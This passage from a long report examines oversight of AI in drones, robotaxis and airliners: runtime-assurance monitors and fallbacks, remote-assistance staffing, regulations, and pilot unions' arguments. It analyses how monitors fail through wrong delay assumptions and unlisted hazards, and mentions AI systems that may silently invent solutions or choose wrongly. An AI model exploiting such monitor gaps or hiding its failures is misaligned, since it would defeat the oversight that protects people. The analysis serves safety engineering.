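| Unproven function | Complex function | The AI that picks a landing site and steers towards it | No |
| Data check | Input manager | Compares position, speed and heading with one another | Yes |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | Calculates whether the drone can still stop in time | Yes |
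| Switch | RTA switch | Passes on commands from either the AI or the fallback | Yes |
| Fallback | Recovery function | Brakes to a hover, then lands at a prepared site | Yes |

How much proof the other four parts need depends on what could happen if the AI failed.

On a normal flight the AI steers, but its commands reach the motors only through the switch. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether the measurements agree. If the satellite receiver reports a jump of 300 metres in one second while the speed sensor reads 20 metres per second, at least one of them is wrong. Without this check, a monitor given a false position would enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

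The monitor can track the AI's commands, the drone's movements or both. It uses an inner and an outer line. If the drone crosses the inner line, the fallback takes over, and the designers planned for this. The drone must never cross the outer line, and if it does, runtime assurance has failed.

The switch must always pass on exactly one set of commands, and changing over must not cause a dangerous jolt. The fallback must be ready the moment the monitor selects it, and it may use only data that has passed the input manager's checks. It therefore can't rely on the AI's unchecked assessment of which field looks empty, and somebody has to prepare its landing sites before take-off.

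A drone can have several fallbacks, ranked for example by risk. ASTM also allows a human to be one of them. A machine then does the monitoring and a person takes over when alerted, which is very close to EASA's remote oversight.

### When to switch

The switching rule has no universal form, and engineers have to design it for each system. For a drone flying straight at a boundary, it follows from school physics. Let *v* be the drone's speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake, *a* its braking and *m* a safety margin. The monitor should switch once the remaining distance falls to

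v·t + v²/(2a) + m.

The first term is the distance the drone covers before it reacts, and the second is its braking distance. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a margin of 15 metres, this gives

10 + 50 + 15 = 75 metres.

If all the figures are right, the drone stops 15 metres short of the boundary. But if the true delay is 2 seconds, perhaps because the position data arrives late, the drone flies 40 metres before it brakes and needs another 50 to stop. It needs 90 metres, even without a margin, and has only 75. Although the monitor applies its rule correctly, the drone crosses the boundary at about 11 metres per second and comes to rest 15 metres beyond it, because the rule assumed too short a delay.

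The other figures can be wrong too. In each row below, the monitor switches at 75 metres:

| What differs from the plan | Distance needed to stop | Where the drone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 m | 15 m inside |
| The AI accelerates at 4 m/s² during the delay | 71 m | 4 m inside |
| The delay is 1.25 s | 75 m | On the boundary |
| The drone brakes at only 3 m/s² | About 77 m | About 2 m outside |
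| A tailwind raises the speed over the ground to 25 m/s | About 91 m | About 16 m outside |
| The delay is 2 s | 90 m | 15 m outside |

If the monitor relies on an airspeed sensor, it will underestimate how fast the drone is moving over the ground in the tailwind. The 15-metre margin covers only three quarters of a second of extra delay. ASTM therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

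The formula treats the drone's speed as constant during the delay, but the AI still controls the drone then and could speed it up, as the row about acceleration shows. A careful designer therefore assumes the AI will give the worst command it can. Reachability analysis makes this systematic by calculating the states the drone could reach next. The monitor switches to the fallback if even one of those states would leave the fallback unable to recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes how a system can do this during operation, within the available computing time.

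The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the AI. Once the drone's speed is zero, the formula requires only the 15-metre margin, which is exactly the distance that remains. A monitor that also used this formula to return control could do so at once, and the AI might head for the same boundary again. ASTM calls rapid switching back and forth "chattering" and tells designers to prevent it. They could, for instance, require the drone to be 100 metres inside the boundary and the AI's planned route to lead away from it. ASTM also accepts that returning control is sometimes undesirable, so an operator could choose to end the delivery after one switch.

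### Where the protection holds

A monitor is useless if the fallback can't deal with what it detects. For each fallback, ASTM has designers work out the set of situations *F* in which it provably keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor they work out the set *M* in which it provably detects trouble. The system is protected only where the two overlap:

protected = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Over a lake, for example, the boundary monitor may work perfectly, but the landing fallback fails because the drone has nowhere to land. The lake is then outside the protected set, and the designer has to make sure the drone doesn't fly there under this system.

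Taken literally, the formula can overstate protection. It counts the landing pad as protected because the boundary monitor and a fallback that stops the drone in mid-air both work above the pad, but neither can detect a person standing there. Designers would have to repeat the calculation for each hazard to find that gap.

The protected set can also be smaller than it needs to be. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the main controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the safe controller recovers. Suppose the drone usually brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but the engineers can prove only 2. The braking distance in the formula doubles to 100 metres, and the switching distance rises from 75 metres to 125. The AI loses 50 metres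 of usable space at every edge because the engineers cannot prove that the drone brakes as well as it usually does.

Their remedy, developed for mobile robots, is to use several safe controllers and calculate the recoverable region during operation, for the current conditions. In their tests, the design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. This is good evidence that the method can contain a learned controller. But the robots' task was to follow a path, and a computer can measure an error in that task in metres.

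### What EASA asks of the overseer

EASA's June 2026 draft requires the operational oversight system to be independent, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The blog covers only the draft's opening chapters and gives no figure for how many failures the system must catch and no list of what it must record.

The 2024 issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* is more specific, although it covers only Levels 1 and 2. It describes a "safety net" that monitors the AI's output in real time, disables the AI if necessary and recovers through a conventional backup. The need for a safety net grows with the AI's level and with how critical its function is. The safety assessment determines how independent the safety net has to be from the AI.

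EASA expects the responsible organisation to keep assessing safety with operational data, look for trends that reduce safety margins, and correct any it finds. Outside parties, including the authorities, must be able to audit the system.

EASA gives the safety net a smaller role than the engineers' case does. In the 2024 issue, the net covers the risk that remains when a developer can't fully explain the learned model or fully assure how it learned. It can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. ASTM goes further by offering runtime assurance as an alternative to proving the function at the design stage, though it too warns designers against substituting a monitor for good design of the unproven function.

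EASA also said in 2024 that it would at first accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft items. It ruled out lowering the assurance level of items within the learned part, which suggests that a developer couldn't add a monitor and then build the AI to a lower standard.

The blog reports that the 2026 draft does allow a reduction of one level for an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A special EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Fitting a monitor would not be enough to earn the reduction, because it depends on the safety benefit of the AI itself. The claim that nobody needs to prove the learned function therefore still goes beyond what the regulator accepts.

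### Hazards that nobody listed

A pilot watching the camera feed sees a woman beside the landing pad waving both arms. The pilot doesn't know what is wrong but holds the drone back, and then notices a cable strung across the yard. An automatic monitor with no entry for waving or cables would let the drone descend.

ASTM's definitions have the same gap. The standard defines a "safe state" as one in which the aircraft is within acceptable limits. If nobody has written a limit that covers cables, a drone descending toward a cable still counts as being in a safe state until it hits the cable.

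Engineers can solve part of this problem by listing the outcomes they want to prevent instead of every possible cause of an accident. A short list of outcomes can cover a very large number of causes. The boundary monitor, for example, stops the drone at the edge of its corridor whether a gust, a software error or something nobody has thought of sent it there.

The answer works when an instrument can measure the outcome early enough to prevent it, as with position, height and speed. No sensor measures harm in advance, so designers have to replace "don't hurt anyone" with a rule about something measurable, such as warm objects within 15 metres of the pad. The cable is cold, so that rule doesn't cover it, even though everyone agrees that nobody should be hurt.

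Monitoring works best when the correct answer is already known. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, uses a huge table of precalculated data. Developers want to compress the table with neural networks so that it fits on aircraft computers, but the networks introduce errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid, also called a Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Developers can check such a system against the original table, but there is no table that lists the correct decision for every landing pad.

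### What a cautious monitor costs

A designer worried about the 2-second delay can add it to the formula, which raises the switching distance to 40 + 50 + 15 = 105 metres. Suppose the corridor is 150 metres wide, which leaves 75 metres on each side of a drone in the middle. With the original rule, the AI could fly towards either edge at up to 20 metres per second before the monitor took over. With the new rule, the monitor would take over at just above 15 metres per second. If the AI often swerves faster than that to avoid birds, the monitor will often interrupt manoeuvres that would have ended safely.

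ASTM wants the specification to state an acceptable false-alarm rate, so someone has to decide how many interrupted flights the operator can tolerate. A different design, the safety filter, can avoid a complete handover by correcting the AI's commands during operation, but Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters introduce chattering of their own.

The two sides can also exchange information. In a variant called Neural Simplex, the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception, the part of a system that detects objects. For the drone, the boundary monitor could send the AI its remaining distance to the boundary, so that the AI slows down before the monitor has to act.

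Information that flows only from the monitor to the AI does little harm to the monitor's independence. If the monitor also uses the AI's picture of the world, an error in that picture can affect both. Sharing it would reduce false alarms but make it harder for the developer to show EASA that the monitor is independent. Even monitors that share no data can fail at the same time from a common cause.

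### Human judgement before and after the flight

The engineers reply to the woman beside the pad that people still exercise judgement, but at other times. Before the flight, people choose the limits, the margin, the fallback and the false-alarm rate. They can spend weeks on these choices and debate them with colleagues, whereas a pilot may have three seconds. EASA's development process also includes an independent verification step after the AI has been trained. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's software expert, described this step to Aviation Week as "a final gate" before conventional testing. The engineers' argument does not settle whether judgement at those times legally counts as human oversight.

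After a flight, people can learn from the records even when nothing went wrong. If drones that used to stop 15 metres inside the boundary now stop 5 metres inside, either the delay has doubled to one second or the brakes have weakened to about 3.3 metres per second squared. An engineer can find out which before any drone crosses the boundary, whereas a pilot watching a single flight would see only that the drone stopped in time.

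Such records won't reveal a missing limit unless something draws attention to it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to collect real-world data. A company could use them to test the operational oversight system as well as the AI. A pilot would stay in charge while the oversight system ran alongside without any power to act. Whenever the pilot stepped in and the oversight system raised no alarm, reviewers would ask whether the pilot had been too cautious or had noticed a hazard missing from the list.

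This lets the engineers use what people notice to set new limits, and it is their best answer to the incomplete list. It finds rare hazards slowly, though. If pilots who could be relied on to notice an unlisted hazard saw none in 3,000 shadow flights, the company could claim with 95% confidence that such hazards occur on fewer than one flight in 1,000. A fleet that makes 100 deliveries a day could still meet one every ten days.

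## The case for a human who is called only when needed

Companies that run driverless cars have people on call for situations that nobody listed in advance. The car does all the driving. When it can't interpret something, it sends a request to a person at a remote centre, who looks at the camera images and suggests what to do. This is close to EASA's remote oversight, and thousands of vehicles already work this way.

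The case for this arrangement depends on the vehicle being able to reach a safe state by itself and stay there, for instance by parking at the roadside. The person then never has to react fast. They can spend half a minute working out what a handwritten detour sign means, and they don't have to sit through hours of uneventful driving waiting to be needed.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the US, has a safety requirement that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora was one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) evaluates their replies.

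Getting approval is also easier for an operator whose vehicle is safe unaided. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), which sets out the French transport ministry's method, requires a system that relies on remote intervention to operate safely to include that intervention in its safety demonstration. The operator would then have to show that its staff answer quickly and correctly enough. If the vehicle can always make itself safe, a late answer delays and annoys passengers but shouldn't hurt anyone.

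### One request from start to finish

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a driverless delivery van's lane, and the only way round it is to cross a solid white line. The times below are invented, except for the two transmission delays. Both are the median that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, reports for its American centres.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The van detects the branch, finds no permitted way round and stops | 2 s |
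| Alert | It sends its pictures and a proposed path to a free agent | 0.15 s |
| Rebuilding the picture | The agent works out where the van is, what is blocking it and whether anything is coming | 10 s |
| Decision | The agent approves the path, draws another or tells the van to wait | 5 s |
| Command | The answer travels back | 0.15 s |
| Execution | The van checks that the path is still clear and sets off | 3 s |

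The whole exchange takes about 20 seconds, of which the network accounts for only 0.3. The agent spends most of those 20 seconds working out the vehicle's situation, having been looking at a different vehicle a moment earlier. Using an agent in the Philippines, where Waymo's median delay is 250 milliseconds each way, would add 0.2 seconds.

A van that kept moving at 50 km/h would cover about 280 metres in those 20 seconds, so it has to stop before the agent can help. Motional, another of the seven companies, writes in its letter that its car comes to a safe stop at an unfamiliar traffic control and then sends the agent the context and a proposed plan. Waymo's cars also send requests while driving, sometimes about situations they could handle without help. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered.

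None of this starts if the van fails to detect the branch, just as the drone that misreads its landing pad sends no alert.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle decides whether and how to act on it. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. A 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, makes this distinction, and Aurora and Waymo say they follow it.

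Delay matters far more in remote driving. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres in that time, so the driver would be steering by a picture of where the car was. No research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

Aurora, May Mobility and Motional have designed their vehicles so that nobody can drive them remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to fetch it. Its staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph off a fast road and onto the shoulder. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

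All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had spotted a cyclist about to enter its path. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport accident investigator, found that another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. The agent seems more likely to have misread the picture, since a bus normally keeps its sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second.

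The two cases show that the right to refuse advice works when the car can check that advice. The car could detect the cyclist, so it could check the advice against its own sensors. When a car requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it has little to check the answer against, so the agent's judgement decides what happens even though the car is formally free to reject it.

### What the companies disclosed

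The table combines the companies' letters with the further answers they gave the senator's office. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Usual delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) | Not published |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not published |
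| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not published |
| Zoox | United States | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not published | Not published |

Waymo was the most open about staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) compares that with a fleet of some 3,000 robotaxis, which makes about 43 cars per agent. Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a US-based team.

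Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

None of the seven would disclose how often people help their vehicles, but Waymo's published figures at least set an upper limit. With 70 agents working at any time and 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour, the average trip could take up no more than about 105 seconds of an agent's time. The true figure must be lower, because agents wait between requests and some of them deal with collisions. People therefore can't be secretly driving the cars for most of the journey, though an agent could still be advising several times on every trip.

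In 2022, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. They now account for about 6%, which shows that its cars have improved at getting round such obstacles relative to the other situations in which they need remote help. The percentages don't show whether the total number of requests has fallen, or by how much.

### How many people a fleet needs

Take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and suppose a request takes one minute to deal with. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, which is 500 minutes of work. That would keep

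500 / 60 ≈ 8.3

people busy without a break. Twelve people would be busy 69% of the time.

The spare 31% is there because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, and some take much longer than a minute while others take a few seconds, the standard queueing formula for call centres (Erlang C) gives these results:

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
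|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 s |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 s |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 s |

Adding three people cuts the average wait from over a minute to three seconds. On an ordinary day, one person for every 83 vehicles is then enough to serve the fleet with hardly any delay. This is the arrangement's economic attraction, since direct monitoring of the same fleet would take at least 1,000 people if each watched one vehicle.

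The result depends heavily on the assumption that requests take one minute on average. If they took two, the fleet would need 16.7 people working without a break, and with only twelve people the queue would keep growing.

The formula also assumes that vehicles request help independently. A power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco, could lead every car in the area to request help at once. If such an event multiplies requests by ten, 5,000 arrive in an hour. Twelve people can answer 720 of them, and answering them all would take 84 people.

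Vehicles that stop and wait for an answer send no further requests, so the flow would slow down, but only because the fleet was coming to a halt. Each moving vehicle now asks five times an hour. The queue stops growing when the moving vehicles send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

720 / 5 = 144 vehicles.

The other 856 would be standing still, each waiting over an hour for an answer. More than half of the fleet would have stopped within the first 12 minutes.

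Operators can reduce this problem in some ways. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, and if they are overloaded it reduces the number of robotaxis available, calls in more people or transfers requests to another centre. Taking cars out of service works well when the load builds up slowly, but it doesn't help cars already stuck at a junction. One person could also answer requests from many vehicles at once, for example by telling them all to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs. This would clear the queue quickly, but a wrong answer would also reach the whole fleet.

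Operators can fairly say that a stopped fleet hurts nobody if the vehicles are out of the way, such as at the kerb. But twenty vans stopped at a crossroads can hold up an ambulance.

### What the rules require of the person

Legislators have mostly accepted that the person on call need not watch all the time. They disagree on whether to require such a person and on what that person may do.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving from outside and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. If the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop, the supervisor has to contact the people inside. The supervisor need not monitor the vehicle continuously, and the law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor. Germany treats remote driving separately.

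*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, provides for a "remote intervention operator" only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. In the original text, which the European Commission has since amended, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, ask a moving one to make a safe stop, or change the route. After a safe stop, the operator can ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but must never drive it. The definition does not limit how many vehicles one operator may look after.

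The United Nations rules are newer and less settled. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Draft Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official of the forum expects it to take effect in January 2027.

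The draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* would define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Another, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. Both terms cover cases in which the vehicle needs support with tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, but still does all of the driving.

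A limit on vehicles per person would be hard to write until the forum settles what the remote person does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark. A manufacturer that needs remote staff would therefore presumably have to justify how many it has. The justification could include a calculation like the one above, provided the calculation covered the bad day.

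In the US, no federal standard limits the delay between a vehicle and its remote staff. Only Florida requires those staff to be in the country, according to a letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office to the companies. Markey is working on legislation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is much further along with drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones now need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with general rules and divide the pilot's role between two people. An operations supervisor would be the "final authority" for the safe operation of all of a company's drones, according to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute. A flight coordinator would provide tactical oversight, according to *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from Drone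 U, another training company.

A supervisor with final authority over a whole fleet can't watch every flight. The job is closer to running the operation than to flying, and it includes making sure that staff are adequately trained. The proposal also sets limits for flight coordinators, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The final limits were not public in mid-July 2026. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the FAA sent the finished rule for White House review on 10 July.

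For autonomous ships, the person on call would work in a remote operations centre on land. A working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has taken the position that every autonomous ship needs a human master who can intervene when necessary but need not be on board. This keeps more of the traditional role than the road rules do, because the master remains responsible for the ship throughout the voyage. The position leaves open how many ships one master could take on.

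### An aircraft can't pull over

The main objection to moving this model into aviation is that an aircraft, unlike a car, can't pull over and wait hours for an answer. A drone that hovers while it waits uses up its battery, and an aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands. The World Economic Forum article describes an air taxi flying over a city when a thunderstorm closes its route, just as its communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor. In that situation, the remote operator may not even receive the air taxi's question.

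Supporters of remote oversight can reply that an aircraft can carry a landing plan that people approved before take-off. The plan names a site within reach of every point on the route. If a problem comes up, the aircraft asks a person for help while staying within reach of the site. The person may find a better option, but if no answer comes, the aircraft lands at the planned site.

For the cargo drone, the time available for an answer is

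battery time left − flight time to the site − time to land.

Suppose the drone has five minutes of battery left above its reserve, the landing site is 2.4 kilometres away, and landing takes one minute. At 20 metres per second the flight takes two minutes, so the person has two minutes to answer. The 20-second exchange from the van example fits easily. But a headwind of 10 metres per second halves the drone's speed over the ground and doubles the flight to four minutes. The person then has no time to answer, and the drone must leave for the site at once.

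Many simultaneous requests for help are a worse problem in the air for the same reason. A storm could prompt every drone in a region to ask for help, and a drone that has two minutes can't wait an hour in the queue. The drones would all follow their landing plans instead. If thirty drones have the same five sites in their plans, somebody must decide beforehand which drone lands where.

Larger aircraft have more time. If an airliner is two hours from the nearest suitable airport and can still fly safely, the person on the ground has plenty of time to understand the problem. But the plan could go out of date during those two hours, because the weather at the airport may change or another aircraft may block the runway.

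The landing plan therefore answers the objection only to the extent that the aircraft can carry it out unaided and check on arrival that the site is still usable. The cargo drone must be able to detect a person on the pad without help. The World Economic Forum article suggests that regulators could let a machine make certain emergency decisions alone and have people review them afterwards. Under such a rule, a remote human can improve many flights, but when an emergency leaves no time for the human to answer, the aircraft depends on its automatic fallback just as it would with nobody on call.

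## The case for keeping a human present with final authority

Pilots' unions would solve the problem of unanswered calls by keeping a person on the aircraft. A pilot in the cockpit can see the runway without a radio link and will already have been following the flight when something goes wrong.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots across Europe, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, set out their terms for AI in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025). They want an AI to offer the pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot would pick one or none, start the action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. These terms fit EASA's Level 1 but leave little room for Level 2, where the AI can start an action by itself, and none for Level 3.

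ECA took the same position on EASA's proposed amendment of November 2025, cautioning in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* against rules that could be interpreted as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. ECA would presumably object more strongly to the full authority in EASA's June 2026 draft.

### What a person on board adds

ECA and IFALPA argue that people are still better at knowing "what to look for", and that an AI at the edge of its design domain may stop responding or invent a solution without telling anyone. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, give two examples that support this argument. The only sign of a fire may be a burning smell, which the pilot traces by isolating parts of the electrical or air-conditioning system and watching for a change. If somebody forges the satellite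 signal, the aircraft may show a plausible but false position without raising an alarm, so detection depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

Engineers can add a smoke sensor or a second source of position data once they know about these cases, but the unions' claim is about cases nobody has identified yet.

A captain can also decide to break a rule. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (2025) points out that international rules give the pilot-in-command final authority over the flight, and that EU rules allow pilots to deviate from procedures in an emergency. If an airliner is on fire, the captain may fly through closed airspace to reach the nearest runway. A monitor that enforces declared limits would keep the aircraft out of that airspace unless a designer had foreseen the exception.

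ECA calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, partly because a captain can put safety ahead of the airline's commercial interests. An automatic overseer lacks this independence because the company sets its thresholds. An operator that finds false alarms too expensive can raise the threshold for the whole fleet in an afternoon, but it would have to pressure its captains one at a time. ECA acknowledges that airlines do pressure pilots, so this protection is incomplete.

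Sharing the risk gives a pilot on board every reason to avoid a crash, but that motive adds less to the supporters' case than it seems to. Wilson (2016), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that most accidents come from inadvertent crew errors, and a strong wish to survive doesn't prevent those. A pilot on board can also be disabled by the same emergency that endangers the aircraft. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Rutten and colleagues therefore assume that an aircraft approved for a reduced crew would start its emergency descent automatically.

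The pilots' unions ECA and IFALPA write that as long as pilots remain accountable for the outcome, they must keep a matching degree of control. They also fear that shared authority would tempt pilots to make choices that shift the blame rather than give the best result. But a legislator could make the operator accountable instead of the pilot, so this argument from responsibility doesn't by itself require a human in the cockpit.

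### The study of flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres examined for EASA whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They published their results in June 2025, with a separate preliminary report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) on flights with a single pilot throughout.

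For the reduced-crew report, the researchers described how two pilots handle a flight today, then worked through 25 scenarios with one of them asleep. The scenarios include fire, engine failure, a fuel leak, a sick passenger, a hijacking and the collapse of the pilot at the controls. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and system failures. In the concept they tested, one pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and be briefed.

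| What the second pilot normally does | What the researchers found about doing without |
|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or confused | No single instrument measures every form of incapacitation |
| Checks decisions | One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned |
| Takes over at once | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |
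| Shares the work | Workload can become high in a complex failure, though it varied a lot between crews |
| Helps a colleague stay alert | 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep |

A second pilot is hard to replace, even for the task of noticing that the other pilot has collapsed. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. One proposed substitute is to have cabin crew visit the cockpit every 15 minutes. If the collapse could happen at any moment between visits, they would discover it after seven and a half minutes on average, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew at all. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between them and a pilot flying alone can't leave the seat.

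Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety, which differs from showing that the reduced crew is less safe. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems they are developing to support the lone pilot, and that the comparison used today's cockpit as its reference. In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

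IFALPA cited the study's conclusion to the assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and argued that automation can't make up for a missing second pilot without compromising safety. The study supports that claim for existing cockpits but can't show whether it holds for future ones.

The second pilot oversees the first, so the manufacturers would need a system that emulates this oversight while the second pilot sleeps. The main obstacle was subtle failure, such as a pilot who is awake but making odd choices. A colleague can notice this from an illogical input or a change in skin colour, and then ask a question. An overseer of software wouldn't have to watch for fainting, but an AI can also choose the wrong airport while every instrument shows that it is working normally.

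The study compared two pilots with one, so it provides no direct evidence about the step from one pilot to none.

### How often pilots step in

Crews have to respond to aircraft malfunctions on 20% of flights, according to the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration. The North American pilots' union ALPA traces the figure to line operations safety audits, in which trained observers who know the job watch crews on normal flights. The figure is therefore better evidence than incident reports, which cover only flights that somebody thought worth reporting.

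ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) builds a striking comparison on this figure. Between 2007 and 2016, jets worldwide completed about 629,000 flights for every accident. ALPA calculates that pilots kept flights safe more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributed to an accident. The sum works if human error contributes to 80% of accidents:

629,000 / 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 157,000.

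The calculation counts every malfunction that a crew dealt with as a flight that the crew saved. Many of those flights would have landed safely anyway, and nobody knows how many. That number matters a great deal for anyone who wants to replace the crew. Suppose a machine made no errors of its own and prevented every accident to which human error now contributes. It would still be worse than the crew if the dangerous malfunctions it failed to handle outnumbered the accidents it prevented.

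| Malfunctions that would cause an accident if nobody acted | Dangerous malfunctions for each accident with human error | Share the machine must handle to match the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 157 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 16 | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1.6 | 36% |

The 20% figure doesn't distinguish the first case, where the unions are right to demand extraordinary evidence, from the last, where a mediocre machine would be an improvement.

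People who want fewer pilots usually start from accident statistics. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) cites statistics showing that the flight crew is a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA report, gives a figure of up to 80% for human error in accidents generally. It also describes how Uber reasoned that because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, its planned air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

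Holbrook and colleagues reply with a story from the Second World War. Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there hadn't come back. Aviation has the opposite gap in its data, because investigators study crashes but not the flights on which a pilot avoided a problem, for example by slowing down early. The researchers interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers and learned that people rarely report such actions because they see them as part of the job.

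The unequal records weaken the case against pilots but don't prove that we should keep them. A harmless slip on an uneventful flight can leave as little trace as a clever adjustment. Safety audits record some of both, although observers can easily miss it when a pilot prevents a problem before it appears.

Real flights often deviate from the plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than ten million arrivals at 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the published heights and one mile of the published route. ALPA cites data showing that one flight in ten follows the plan the crew first entered into the computer. The arrival data don't explain the deviations, which could be sensible responses to storms. Air traffic controllers also redirect aircraft all the time, and a machine could follow their instructions too. But the figures show the risk of deriving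 operational limits from written procedures. A monitor that enforced those margins around the published arrival would have raised an alarm on about seven flights in eight.

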